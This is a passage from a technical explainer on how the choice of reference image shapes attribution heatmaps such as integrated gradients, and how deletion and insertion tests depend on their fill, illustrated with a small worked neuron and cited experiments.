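Without the two smoothness terms, this procedure follows the neuron's gradient straight down to the nearest root and gives the same heatmap as the nearest-root search, (0.33, 1.33, 0.33). In a deep network, it could end at an adversarial example, which is partly why Martino and Tschiatschek added the smoothness terms. Removing both terms made the heatmaps score worse on all six ImageNet networks they tested.

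Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods. Its clearest advantage was on an insertion test that also measures whether the size of the relevances matches the change in confidence. It had the highest average there on five of the six networks. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.597, compared with 0.577 for BlurIG and 0.443 for integrated gradients. On the ordinary insertion test, which uses only the order of the pixels, BlurIG led with 0.563 to FRInGe's 0.492. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that BlurIG may have benefited because the tests also blurred the pixels.

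More than one image can give a uniform prediction, so the image that FRInGe reaches depends on the smoothness penalties and step limits. The classifier's prediction for that image may not be uniform. The relevances add up to the difference in logit between the picture and that image, apart from numerical error. Stricter limits on the pixel changes usually brought the sum closer to this difference, but left the final prediction further from uniform.

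## What makes a reference image non-informative

Most of the methods so far compare the picture with an input that should contain no evidence for the explained class. Sundararajan and colleagues advise that this reference image should have a score near zero and "convey a complete absence of signal". With a near-zero reference score, the relevances add up to the explained picture's score rather than to a difference between two scores. The absence of signal is meant to ensure that whatever appears in the heatmap comes from the explained picture and not from the reference.

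Neither condition implies the other. Their example is a photograph of a microscope with a tiny adversarial change that brings its score for "elephant" to zero. The image is still full of structure, and traces of the microscope may appear in a heatmap that should explain an elephant. Conversely, a blank image can have a substantial score. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, gave an all-black image to DETR, a network that locates and labels objects, and it returned boxes and class scores.

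"Absence of signal" is also ambiguous. For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image, partly because people would consider it empty. For text they recommend a word vector of zeros, which corresponds to no word at all. They justify it by the way training shrinks the vectors of unimportant words, so here absence is a property of the network. The literature uses at least four meanings of "non-informative":

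- The image looks empty to people.
- The explained class has a score of zero.
- The classifier is undecided among all classes.
- The classifier's internal features are silent, meaning that the layer before the class scores outputs only zeros.

### Four shades of grey

A small classifier can show how these meanings differ. Its only internal feature is the neuron from the running example, with output $h(x) = \max(0, x_1 + 2x_2 - x_3 - 1)$. The last layer computes a logit of $h - 0.5$ for class A and a constant logit of 1 for class B. For the picture (2, 1, 1), $h$ is 2, the logit of A is 1.5 and the probability of A is 0.62. The table lists integrated gradients explanations of the logit of A, with uniform grey images as references.

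| Shade of all three pixels | What is neutral about it | $h$ | Logit of A | Probability of A | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, black | the feature is silent | 0 | −0.5 | 0.18 | (1.33, 1.33, −0.67) |
| 0.5 | the feature is silent | 0 | −0.5 | 0.18 | (1.5, 1, −0.5) |
| 0.75 | the logit of A is zero | 0.5 | 0 | 0.27 | (1.25, 0.5, −0.25) |
| 1.25 | both classes are equally probable | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | (0.75, −0.5, 0.25) |

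All four images look empty, but each meets only one of the other three conditions. The choice of image also affects the signs, since pixel 2 supports class A in the first three rows and counts against it in the last. An image can also be neutral for the classifier without looking empty. Both classes are equally probable at (1.5, 1, 1), which is the same as the picture except that pixel 1 is slightly darker.

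The two conditions, an undecided classifier and a near-zero probability for the explained class, agree more closely when there are more classes. A classifier that is undecided among 1,000 classes gives each a probability of 0.001, which is close to zero, but one that is undecided between two classes gives each 0.5. In either case, a near-zero probability for the explained class doesn't imply indecision, since the classifier may be certain of another class.

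### Images that look empty to people

The best argument for a plain black image is that the comparison is obvious to everyone. Cui and Fan argue that people describe an image relative to black without saying so, just as they state a car's speed relative to the road. In DETR, the natural zero points are a black image for the input, the corner of the coordinate system for the box, and a probability of zero for the class. The network generally doesn't map the black image to the other two. Cui and Fan therefore fix the reference at the input, because finding an image that produces a desired output is almost impossible, and accept whatever the network outputs for black as the starting value.

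Using a black reference image makes the comparison explicit, but it doesn't make black neutral for the network. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes black images from white ones. For that classifier, a black image is the clearest possible evidence for one class.

Ordinary classifiers show a milder version of the problem. Picard and colleagues replaced whole pictures with fills commonly used to hide pixels, such as solid colours, random noise and shuffled pixels, and looked at the five classes that a ResNet50V2 trained on ImageNet rated most probable. They write in the main text that the network confidently predicted classes for most of the fills, but in the appendix, which shows eight, they report high confidence for some. Either way, an image with nothing recognisable in it can still be strong evidence for a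 class.

An all-zero input may not look empty to a medical expert. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* that such references are often semantically meaningless in medicine. In their example from manometry, which records pressure inside the body, references made of zeros, blur and random noise all produced relevance outside the region that mattered.

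### Missingness bias

The problem also arises when only part of the image is blank. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "missingness bias" for errors caused by the replacement pixels rather than by the loss of the original ones.

They removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from a subset of 10,000 ImageNet pictures. For the convolutional network ResNet-50, they did this by turning the patches black. The network's predictions on complete pictures were spread roughly evenly over the classes, but when they blacked out a random half of each picture, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". For example, the network classified a randomly masked picture of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, which the grid of black squares resembles.

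The network changed its predictions quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, so the loss of evidence is an unlikely explanation. Jain and colleagues also measured how closely each new label was related to the old one in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. With a quarter of the picture masked, the new labels were already largely unrelated to what remained visible.

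With a vision transformer, one can also remove parts of an image by leaving their patches out of the calculation, since each patch includes its position. This doesn't work with a convolutional network, which slides its filters across a complete grid. When Jain and colleagues left out patches, the transformer ViT-S kept its original predictions even with large parts of the image missing. When a prediction did change, the new label was usually related to the old one.

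The main comparison changes both the network and the method of removal, so it doesn't show that a transformer would be equally stable with black patches. In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues trained new networks on pictures with a random half of the patches missing. The retrained ResNet-50 was much more stable than the original, while the transformer behaved about the same as before. The bias therefore seems to come mostly from unfamiliar inputs rather than from convolution itself. But retraining produces a different network, whose heatmaps don't necessarily explain the original one.

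Leaving out patches comes closest to real absence, but it works only for whole patches and doesn't provide the pixel values that integrated gradients needs at the start of its path. A transformer with a separate classification token may also still favor a class when every patch is gone, because it returns class probabilities that then depend only on constants it learned in training.

### Images on which the classifier is undecided

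Tan distinguishes references that are uninformative for people, for the data and for the model. Black images belong to the first group and the average training image to the second. Tan argues that hardly anyone had proposed a reference for the model, and suggests the input with the highest entropy:

$$x' = \arg\max_{z}\ H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(g(z))\big), \qquad H(P) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c \log P_c.$$

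Here $g(z)$ is the list of logits for image $z$, and $P_c$ is the probability of class $c$. The entropy $H$ is zero when the classifier is certain of one class and reaches its maximum, $\log C$, when all $C$ classes are equally probable. Gradient ascent finds a high-entropy image by repeatedly changing the pixels in the direction that raises the entropy. The same image can then serve as the reference for every picture the network classifies.

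To test the idea, Tan built tables of 10,000 examples in which only some features determined the label, so the correct explanation was known. Small networks learned these tables perfectly. Tan then computed integrated gradients from references that had the same value in every feature, and varied that value over the valid range. The explanations were closest to the correct one near the value where the entropy peaked.

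Handwritten digits have no known correct explanation, so Tan combined the heatmaps of several methods as a substitute. In two networks, the shade that best reproduced this combined heatmap was nearly the same as the shade at the entropy peak. In two others, the peak was far from zero, and the best shade moved in the same direction but didn't match the peak exactly. This may explain why an all-zero reference often works, because zero is near the entropy peak in some networks. The evidence is weaker than for the tables because the methods behind the combined heatmap may depend on their own references.

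The maximum-entropy reference also adjusts to the way a program stores brightness. If the small classifier receives normalised values $z = x - 1$ and its bias changes to compensate, the reference moves from 1.25 to 0.25, which is the same shade, and the heatmap doesn't change. A reference fixed at zero would change from black to grey.

Still, as with the uniform predictions in FRInGe, more than one image qualifies. Every image with $h = 1.5$ leaves the small classifier undecided, including (1.5, 1, 1), which is nearly the original picture. In a deep network, the result of gradient ascent can depend on where it starts. High entropy can also result from either missing or balanced evidence. A photograph with equally strong signs of a cat and a dog can leave a two-class classifier just as undecided as an empty image.

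### References on the boundary of a decision

Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, call a value $\alpha$ neutral if someone's decision depends on whether the model's output is above or below it. Suppose a bank refuses credit when the predicted probability of default exceeds 0.2. Its neutral value is then 0.2, although the classifier itself is most undecided at 0.5. With a reference chosen at that value, the heatmap shows what moved a customer across the bank's threshold.

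Infinitely many inputs can produce the neutral output, so Izzo and colleagues add a condition they call fairness. For a single neuron with weights $\theta_j$, they consider only references of the form

$$x'_j = \begin{cases} C_j^{-1}(p) & \text{if } \theta_j > 0,\\ C_j^{-1}(1-p) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $C_j^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a fraction $p$ of the data for feature $j$ lies. At $p = 0$, every feature has the value that lowers the output most, and at $p = 1$ the value that raises it most. The output changes continuously in between, so some $p$ must give the neutral value.

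If each pixel's values in the small classifier are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the reference is $(2p,\ 2p,\ 2 - 2p)$ and the sum inside the neuron is $8p - 3$. Both classes are equally probable when the sum is 1.5, so $p = 0.5625$ and the reference is (1.13, 1.13, 0.88). Integrated gradients then gives the heatmap (0.88, −0.25, −0.13). The uniform shade of 1.25 is just as neutral, but its heatmap was (0.75, −0.5, 0.25), with the opposite sign for pixel 3. The fairness condition determines which reference to use, but it relies on the convention that equal ranks in the data are equally neutral.

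In a network with hidden layers, Izzo and colleagues repeat the calculation for every neuron, working backwards from the output. This gives a separate reference for each copy of a first-layer neuron, so the comparison can't be shown as a single input. The amount of computation also grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

They tested the method on artificial tables with five features and on credit card default data, but not on images. As they replaced features with reference values, only their method steadily reduced the absolute value of the log-odds to zero on both datasets. This was expected because they had chosen references with an output of 0.5, where the log-odds are zero. When they instead retrained the network after removing features, references drawn from the data did best on the artificial tables, and the neutral reference did best on the credit card data.

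### Silencing the internal features

Picard and colleagues examine the network's internal features. A classifier's last layer multiplies these features by weights and adds one bias per class. If every feature is zero, the logits equal the biases and no longer depend on anything the network has detected.

To find such an image, they use the Fourier transform, which writes a picture as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. They set the magnitudes $r$ to the average over a set of photographs and adjust only the phases $\varphi$:

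$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\ \big\| f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\|_2^2, \qquad x' = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi^*}).$$

$\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, and $f_\ell$ is the network up to the second-to-last layer. The objective is the sum of the squared features, so it reaches zero only if every feature is zero. Fixing the magnitudes makes the result more like a natural image. Because these magnitudes are non-zero, the image always has some contrast, so it can't look blank to people even if all the network's features are zero.

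Picard and colleagues defend this by arguing that human ideas of emptiness are the wrong standard, because what counts as empty for a network depends on the images it was trained on. The optimised images differed greatly across nine ImageNet networks. This supports their argument, but it also means that no single image can serve as a neutral reference for all networks.

A non-informative reference is also meant to give nearly equal logits for every class. When its features are all zero, the logits equal the last layer's biases, so those biases must be nearly equal too. In the small classifier the biases are −0.5 and 1, so a reference with all-zero features gives class A a probability of 0.18. What a zero feature means also depends on the network. After a ReLU, zero is the lowest possible value, but if features can be negative, as in many transformers, zero is in the middle of the range.

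The optimised image could still be unlike anything in the training data. Picard and colleagues measure this by the distance between its features and those of the nearest training image. If its features are all zero, this distance equals the length of the shortest feature vector in the training set. Setting the features to zero therefore limits how unusual the image is for the network, but the limit is useful only if some training image has a short feature vector. In their tests, the optimised image offered a better compromise between removing information and staying close to the training data than the other fills. The optimisation problem isn't convex, though, so the search may stop before the features reach zero.

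### Absence in games and in classifiers

The idea of a missing feature comes partly from cooperative game theory, the source of Shapley values and of the cost-sharing rule behind integrated gradients. A game assigns a value $v(S)$ to every group of participants $S$, called a coalition. If three people run a business, $v$ specifies what they earn together and what any two of them would earn without the third. The third person's contribution to that pair is the difference between these amounts, and calculating it doesn't require a substitute for the absent partner.

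*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that a classifier has no equivalent of this. The neuron in the running example needs three numbers, so "the score of pixels 2 and 3 without pixel 1" is undefined. Filling in 0, 1 or 2 for pixel 1 gives scores of 0, 1 and 2, but none of these brightness values means that the pixel is missing.

Sarpong and Commey list three formal substitutes, which correspond to the types of fill described earlier. In each, $x_S$ contains the features that are present:

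| Definition of $v(S)$ | What replaces the absent features | Example for pixels 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reference: $f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$ | fixed values | 0, if pixel 1 becomes black |
| Marginal: $\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\big]$ | values from other inputs | 1, if 0, 1 and 2 are equally common |
| Conditional: $\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$ | values that fit the present features | 2, if pixel 1 is always twice pixel 2 |

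The marginal and conditional definitions agree in general only if the features are independent of one another, which neighbouring pixels never are.

In the earlier blood-sugar example, a reference value of zero is misleading for healthy patients too. Zero describes a dying patient rather than a missing measurement, so a healthy level appears to lower the risk greatly. Expected gradients avoids a fatal reference value by averaging over typical values, but someone still has to choose which patients count as typical.

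*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests that this may only postpone the problem. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) instead learns the substitute from the network, by optimising a reference value for each input variable. Searches from different starting points reached similar values for all but a few variables. In a test on handwritten digits with known correct Shapley values, the learned references were also more accurate than the alternatives. Learning the values makes the choice more repeatable, but they are still ordinary inputs that someone has chosen to treat as "absent".

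### The reference as part of the question

Another response is to treat the reference as part of the question instead of looking for absence. A doctor might ask why a patient's risk is higher than the average patient's, or why it is higher than it was last week. Both questions are sensible, and each needs its own reference. Sarpong and Commey likewise list "Compared to what?" and "What does feature absence mean?" as separate choices.

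Regression, where a model predicts a quantity such as temperature, is the strongest case for this view. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) cite Letzgus and colleagues, who note that a classification often has a well-defined "other" or null class to compare with. A temperature forecast has no such class, and even its zero depends on the unit, since 0 °C is the freezing point of water and 0 kelvin is absolute zero.

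Higgs and colleagues describe an experiment that Mamalakis and colleagues published in 2023. A network received a map of yearly mean temperatures and predicted the global mean. The same prediction had very different explanations depending on the reference:

| Reference map | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| all zeros | Why 15.4 °C and not 0 °C? | broad relevance in the tropics and subtropics |
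| average of 1850–1880 | Which regions made 2022 warmer than the pre-industrial period? | relevance on land and mid-latitude oceans |
| the year 2025 | Which regions made 2022 cooler than 2025, by 0.3 °C? | weak relevance, with no emphasis on El Niño |

None of these maps is a wrong explanation, and neutrality doesn't settle which of the three references to use. A climate scientist interested in warming would choose the second reference because it matches their question.

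Higgs and colleagues trained a network to predict the state of the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified, chaotic three-equation model of convection, a short time ahead. In the original units, the all-zero state is an unstable equilibrium that the system never visits. Standardisation subtracts each variable's mean, so zero becomes the average state. A programmer who standardises the data and uses an all-zero reference is therefore explaining predictions relative to the average state instead of the equilibrium, perhaps without noticing.

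Because the equations are known, Higgs and colleagues could also calculate explanations directly from them. For methods with a reference chosen by the user, and for most methods with a built-in reference, the sizes of the attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the corresponding calculation. Correlations with the calculation meant for the other group were only 0.19 to 0.33. They conclude that the two groups of methods address different questions. But the groups also use different formulas, one adding up slopes along a path and the other using slopes at a single point, so the difference in correlation doesn't measure the effect of the reference alone.

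The best argument for still seeking a neutral reference is that people don't always know what to ask. Someone who doesn't suspect that a bird classifier relies on water may blur only the bird, which excludes the water from the explanation. With a reference that contains no evidence of any kind, the heatmap could show reliance on any part of the picture. Such a reference would also make it harder for someone to compare heatmaps first and then choose the question that gives the one they want.

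Supporters of the other view can reply that the available "neutral" images also exclude things, only less visibly. Under integrated gradients, a black reference gives no relevance to black pixels, even if nobody intended that. Stating the question lets readers judge the comparison, but the answer may still be unreliable because the training data may contain nothing like the reference. Higgs and colleagues note that even an average state may never occur.

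The two views can meet when the question concerns a single property of the picture. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, tested black, white and maximum-entropy references, but also built references that remove one concept, such as stripes, from a network's internal activations $a$. They train a linear detector to tell activations for striped images from others. If $v$ is the detector's direction and $b$ its bias, the reference is

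$$a' = a - (a \cdot v + b)\,\frac{v}{\|v\|^2}.$$

This is the formula for the nearest root of a neuron, applied to the detector's output. At $a'$ that output is zero, which favors neither the presence nor the absence of stripes, and the part of the activations orthogonal to $v$ is unchanged. The zero has a clear meaning because the question is about a specific missing feature. But the detector may have learned something that accompanies stripes in its training images rather than stripes themselves, and there may be no image that produces the activations $a'$.

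## How much heatmaps and their tests change with the reference image

The running neuron has a score of 2 for the picture (2, 1, 1). So far, different references have explained this score with the following heatmaps:

| Reference, and methods that lead to it | Score there | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 black | 0 | (2, 0, 0) |
| Pixel 2 black | 0 | (0, 2, 0) |
| All black with integrated gradients; dimmed root; z-rule | 0 | (1.33, 1.33, −0.67) |
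| Nearest root; w²-rule | 0 | (0.33, 1.33, 0.33) |
| Equal steps in every pixel | 0 | (0.5, 1, 0.5) |
| Pixels 1 and 2 at half brightness; z⁺-rule | 0 | (1, 1, 0) |
| Root on the line to (0, 0, 2); zᴮ-rule | 0 | (0.8, 0.8, 0.4) |
| Root along a direction learned from data | 0 | (0.67, 1.33, 0) |
| Uniform dark grey, 0.5 | 0 | (1.5, 1, −0.5) |
| Uniform middle grey, 1 | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| The picture's own mean, 1.33; full blur | 1.67 | (0.67, −0.67, 0.33) |
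| All white | 3 | (0, −2, 1) |

The first nine heatmaps each add up to 2. The last three add up to 1, 0.33 and −1, because their references have scores above zero. The relevance of pixel 2 ranges from −2 to 2, and each pixel is the most relevant in at least one row. Pixel 1 never has negative relevance, but only because it is white and no reference can be brighter.

Each row correctly accounts for the difference between the picture and its reference, so the choice of reference can't be made from the neuron alone. Researchers have measured how much this choice matters in larger models and tried to find which reference works best. The usual tests can't determine this because they also need a reference image.

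### Shifting every input by a constant

Kindermans and colleagues devised a test that shifts every input by a constant and adjusts the first layer's bias to compensate. The network's scores stay the same for every picture, so a heatmap that changes must depend on how the program stores the picture. Picard and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the reference considerably affects several gradient-based methods.

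Subtracting 1 from each pixel turns the neuron's input picture into (1, 0, 0). Changing the bias from −1 to 1 keeps the score at 2.

| Method | Pixels from 0 to 2 | Pixels from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | (1, 4, 1) | (1, 4, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 2, −1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| z-rule | (1.33, 1.33, −0.67) | (2, 0, 0) |
| w²-rule | (0.33, 1.33, 0.33) | (0.33, 1.33, 0.33) |
| zᴮ-rule with adjusted limits | (0.8, 0.8, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.8, 0.4) |
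| Integrated gradients from zero | (1.33, 1.33, −0.67) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients from the darkest value | (1.33, 1.33, −0.67) | (1.33, 1.33, −0.67) |

The shift doesn't change the slopes, so methods that use only slopes or weights pass. Methods that compare the picture with zero fail, because zero means black in one format and middle grey in the other. Integrated gradients passes if the user specifies the reference as "the darkest possible picture", which stays the same after the shift, but fails if the ​reference is "all zeros", which becomes a different picture. Expected gradients passes because its references are training images, which shift along with the input. The zᴮ-rule passes only if the user adjusts the pixel limits. With the old limits of 0 and 2, it would give (0.67, 0, 1.33) for the shifted picture.

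The program could also subtract a different amount from each pixel. An all-zero reference would then represent the subtracted picture. If the program subtracts (0, 1, 1), integrated gradients from zero gives the heatmap (2, 0, 0). If it subtracts (2, 0, 1), the heatmap is (0, 2, 0). Someone could therefore get the heatmap they prefer through the preprocessing alone, while truthfully reporting a reference of zero and leaving every prediction unchanged.

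A reference image can pass the test without being a good one. A black image and a white image both pass if the user defines them by their appearance, even though their heatmaps for the neuron differ at every pixel.

### References hidden in the formula

Gradient times input fails the shift test even though its user never chooses a reference. Cui and Fan explain this by treating it as integrated gradients with a single step. With $m = 1$ and $x' = 0$, the sum that approximates the integral has only one term:

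$$R_p \approx (x_p - 0)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}(x).$$

If the single step instead uses the gradient at the zero reference, it gives the first-order term of a Taylor expansion around zero. Both this expansion and the previous one failed for the neuron earlier. The neuron's score was 2, but the previous expansion accounted for a score of 3 and this one for 0.

The hidden reference is harder to identify when a method works on a network's internal features instead of the input pixels. Cui and Fan discuss LayerCAM and ODAM, which multiply the features of a chosen layer by their gradients. This implicitly compares the features with all-zero features, which may not correspond to any particular input image. They propose passing an image through the network instead and using the features it produces at that layer as the reference.

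They also reject the advice of Sundararajan and colleagues to look for a reference with a score near zero. They argue that this advice works in classification partly because the softmax pushes most class probabilities close to zero, and that it fails for outputs such as box coordinates. In their view, users may choose any input as the reference, as long as they interpret the heatmap as explaining the difference from that input.

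### Comparing references on photographs and tables

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compared references on 1,000 photographs that Inception V4 classified correctly. The references included blurred copies, the most distant valid image, uniform random noise, Gaussian noise around the picture and samples from the training data. For each reference, the test replaced a growing share of the most relevant pixels with a mean value, or blurred them, and recorded how fast the logit of the correct class fell. A faster fall suggests that the heatmap highlighted pixels that mattered to the network's classification.

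References from the training data and from uniform noise did better than most others. The blurred reference did equally well when the test also hid pixels by blurring them. The article leaves to future work whether uniform noise would likewise gain from a test that hides pixels with uniform noise.

A second test in the article hid one box, centred on the heatmap's centre of mass. All the references did about equally well, and only slightly better than a random heatmap. This is probably because photographs usually have their subject in the middle, so even a random heatmap has its centre of mass in roughly the right place. Every method in the comparison also used 500 samples, although a fixed reference needs fewer samples than a random one to reach a stable result. The article does not name a best reference.

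Sarpong and Commey cite this article for the claim that zero and mean references can disagree about the sign of most features, but the article contains no such measurement. The neuron shows that signs can flip, but it can't show how often this happens in photographs.

In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) ran a similar comparison on five tabular datasets of motion sensor signals, card payments, crime statistics, emails and defendants' records. They tested six kinds of reference with integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two methods that approximate Shapley values. They replaced the most relevant features with random noise and measured the drop in the F1 score, which combines a classifier's precision and recall.

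No reference was best everywhere. Averages over training samples, Gaussian noise around the input, constant values and blurred values often worked well. Uniform noise and the most distant valid input often did no better than a random ranking, even though uniform noise had been among the best references for photographs. Haug and colleagues suggest that these two references produce rows unlike any in the data. References closer to the data tended to give better rankings, but Haug and colleagues leave a detailed analysis to future work.

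The set-up may have helped some references. Haug and colleagues standardised the continuous features, so a constant of zero would be each feature's average rather than an extreme, as black is in an image. Blurring has no obvious meaning in a table, where neighbouring columns may be unrelated, so they blurred each row under 1,000 random column orders and averaged the results. This brings every value closer to a constant, which probably explains why the blurred and constant references performed almost identically. On the card payments data, all the references did equally well.

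### Three references, three rankings

In a 2026 experiment, Kim and colleagues measured how much the reference matters compared with the path from the reference to the picture. They used 500 ImageNet pictures, the ResNet-18 network and three path methods described earlier. The score is the insertion result minus the deletion result, so higher is better.

| Method | Zero image | Mean colour | Blurred copy | Highest minus lowest |
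|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

The paths rank differently with each reference image. With the zero image, the spectral path ranks first and the straight line last. With the mean colour, the guided path ranks first, but with the blurred copy, the straight line ranks above the guided path. Switching from the zero image to the blurred copy raises the straight line's score by 0.147, more than three quarters of the 0.189 gained by keeping the zero image and switching from the straight line to the spectral path.

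Kim and colleagues conclude that their spectral path is robust to the choice of reference, since it has the highest average and the smallest range. The figures support this for the test score, although they come from one network. But their main comparison used the zero image for all three methods, which gives the spectral path its largest lead over the straight line, 0.189. With the blurred copy, the lead is 0.010. Different heatmaps can also get similar scores, because the test uses only the order of the pixels and reduces each heatmap's result to one number.

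The choice of which output to explain can matter about as much as the choice of reference image. When Kim and colleagues explained the logit instead of the probability, the spectral method's score fell in all nine combinations of dataset and network, by 0.129 on average.

### Deletion and insertion, step by step

Most of these comparisons use the deletion test, the insertion test or a close relative. The deletion test works as follows:

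1. Rank the pixels by their relevance in the heatmap.
2. Replace the most relevant pixels with a fill, such as black, blur or noise.
3. Run the classifier and record its score for the class.
4. Replace the next pixels in the ranking and repeat until the fill covers the whole picture.
5. Add up the recorded scores, which gives the area under the curve. A lower total is better, because it means that the score fell early.

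The insertion test starts from the completely filled picture and restores the pixels in the same order. A higher total is better because it means the score rose early.

The deletion and insertion tests are widely used partly because nobody has to mark the correct pixels in advance. The fill serves as a reference image, since it determines the image that the deletion test ends with and the insertion test starts from.

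The next table shows how much this can matter for the neuron. It gives test results for three heatmaps from the start of this section, first with black as the fill and then with white. For this neuron, the test depends only on the order in which a heatmap ranks the pixels.

| Heatmap's reference | Pixel order | Deletion, black fill | Deletion, white fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark grey, 0.5 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 9 |
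| The picture's mean, 1.33 | 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 6 |
| White, 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 4 | 5 |

For example, the first heatmap ranks pixel 1 highest. Making it black reduces the score to 0, and the score stays there as the other two pixels turn black, so the total is 0. With a white fill, pixel 1 is already white, so the score stays at 2. Whitening pixel 2 raises the score to 4, and whitening pixel 3 lowers it to 3, so the total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

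The ranking of the three heatmaps reverses when the fill changes from black to white. The heatmap with the darkest reference is best with a black fill, and the one with the white reference is best with a white fill.

### Why the fill decides the winner for a linear score

Picard and colleagues prove that this happens even for the simplest possible classifier, a linear score $f(x) = \sum_p w_p x_p + b$. Suppose the deletion test replaces pixels with zeros, one at a time. Replacing pixel $p$ lowers the score by $w_p x_p$. If the picture has $d$ pixels, the pixel in position $j$ of the ranking is missing from step $j$ to the last step, which is $d - j + 1$ steps. If $u_j$ is the pixel in position $j$, the total is

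$$\text{Deletion} = d\,f(x) - \sum_{j=1}^{d} (d - j + 1)\, w_{u_j} x_{u_j}.$$

The first pixel in the ranking counts $d$ times and the last only once, so the total is lowest when the largest products $w_p x_p$ come first. Gradient times input ranks the pixels this way. For a linear score, integrated gradients from zero, the random masks of RISE, and hiding one pixel at a time with zeros all give the same ranking.

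Now suppose the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the chosen pixels instead of replacing them. The noise raises each pixel by 0.5 on average, so changing pixel $p$ changes the expected score by $0.5\,w_p$. The best order then depends only on the weights, not on the brightness $x_p$.

Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal for this kind of noise, because both return the weights when the score is linear. However, they state the order the wrong way round. Noise with a positive average raises the score most where the weight is largest, so starting with the smallest weight gives the lowest total. For the linear part of the neuron, the expected total is 6.5 if the pixels are taken in the order 3, 1, 2, and 9.5 in the order 2, 1, 3, which starts with the largest weight. If the noise averaged zero, every order would have the same expected total.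 Their main point still holds after the correction, because the best order for this noise still differs from the best order for zeros.

The argument also extends to any fixed fill $c$. Replacing pixel $p$ then lowers a linear score by $w_p(x_p - c_p)$, which is the pixel's relevance in a Taylor decomposition or integrated gradients with $c$ as the reference. For a linear score, the best heatmap in a deletion test therefore uses the test's fill as its reference, so a test that fills with black would favor a black reference over a white one from the start. Deep networks are not linear, so the match may not be exact, but the argument is consistent with the blurred reference doing well in the 1,000-image comparison when the test also used blur.

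### Rankings on real networks

Picard and colleagues ran the deletion test on more than 15 heatmap methods, using a ResNet-50 and over 2,000 ImageNet pictures, and varied only the fill. Their eleven fills included random noise, single colours, shuffled pixels and pictures with scrambled frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed greatly from one fill to another, so a researcher could make a favoured method look good by choosing a suitable fill.

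The insertion test gave much more stable rankings than the deletion test across 14,000 heatmaps. On a vision transformer, tested with nine fills and 6,000 heatmaps, deletion was as unstable as before, and insertion depended more on the fill than it did on the ResNet.

Kim and colleagues' rankings also depend on the test. They ran the usual insertion and deletion tests on ten methods, then a variant designed to stop the shape of the masked area from revealing the class. On ResNet-18, their spectral method ranked first and BlurIG second in both the usual tests and the variant. But SAMP, which searches for a path by removing and restoring influential pixels, fell from third to eighth. SAMP's search resembles the usual tests, which may have given it an advantage that it lost in the variant. The variant may differ from the usual tests in more than the fill, so this comparison, unlike the one by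 Picard and colleagues, doesn't isolate the fill's effect.

### Scores that come from unfamiliar images

Picard and colleagues offer an explanation for the stable ranking that does not assume the insertion test measures something independent of the fill. The test starts from an image made entirely of fill, which is usually unlike anything the network saw in training. In their account, a heatmap scores well if restoring its top-ranked pixels makes the image resemble the training data in the fewest steps.

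They used the feature distance described earlier to check how much of each score came from out-of-distribution images. On average, these images contributed about 80 percent of the insertion score. Most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data, because the deletion test starts from the original photograph. The insertion test therefore mainly measures how the network behaves on out-of-distribution images, no matter how stable the test's rankings are.

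Lin and colleagues prove a result that shows how serious this could be. Suppose two classifiers differ by at most $\delta$ on realistic images, and no score is larger than $B$ in size. If a picture with some pixels filled in has probability $q$ of being realistic, the expected scores of the two classifiers for the filled pictures differ by at most

$$\delta q + 2B(1 - q).$$

If two classifiers agree on every realistic photograph, $\delta = 0$, and if their scores are probabilities, $B = 1$. When nine out of ten filled pictures are realistic, the classifiers' average scores can differ by up to 0.2. When only half are realistic, the limit is 1, which is no restriction because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Two classifiers that behave identically in ordinary use could therefore receive quite different test results. Lin and colleagues mention earlier work in which people modified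 models so that two popular explanation methods no longer revealed the models' reliance on sensitive features.

A better fill would remove the object and still produce a realistic picture. The common fills do one at the expense of the other. The image that Picard and colleagues optimised to suppress the network's internal features is a better compromise, but the same image still has to replace the missing pixels in every picture.

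Inpainting causes a different problem for these tests. In one example, one heatmap selected random-looking pixels and another selected a structured region. A diffusion model filled in both sets of holes realistically and reconstructed a picture with the same content each time. The two heatmaps therefore received the same deletion score, so the test could not distinguish between them.

### Retraining the network on altered pictures

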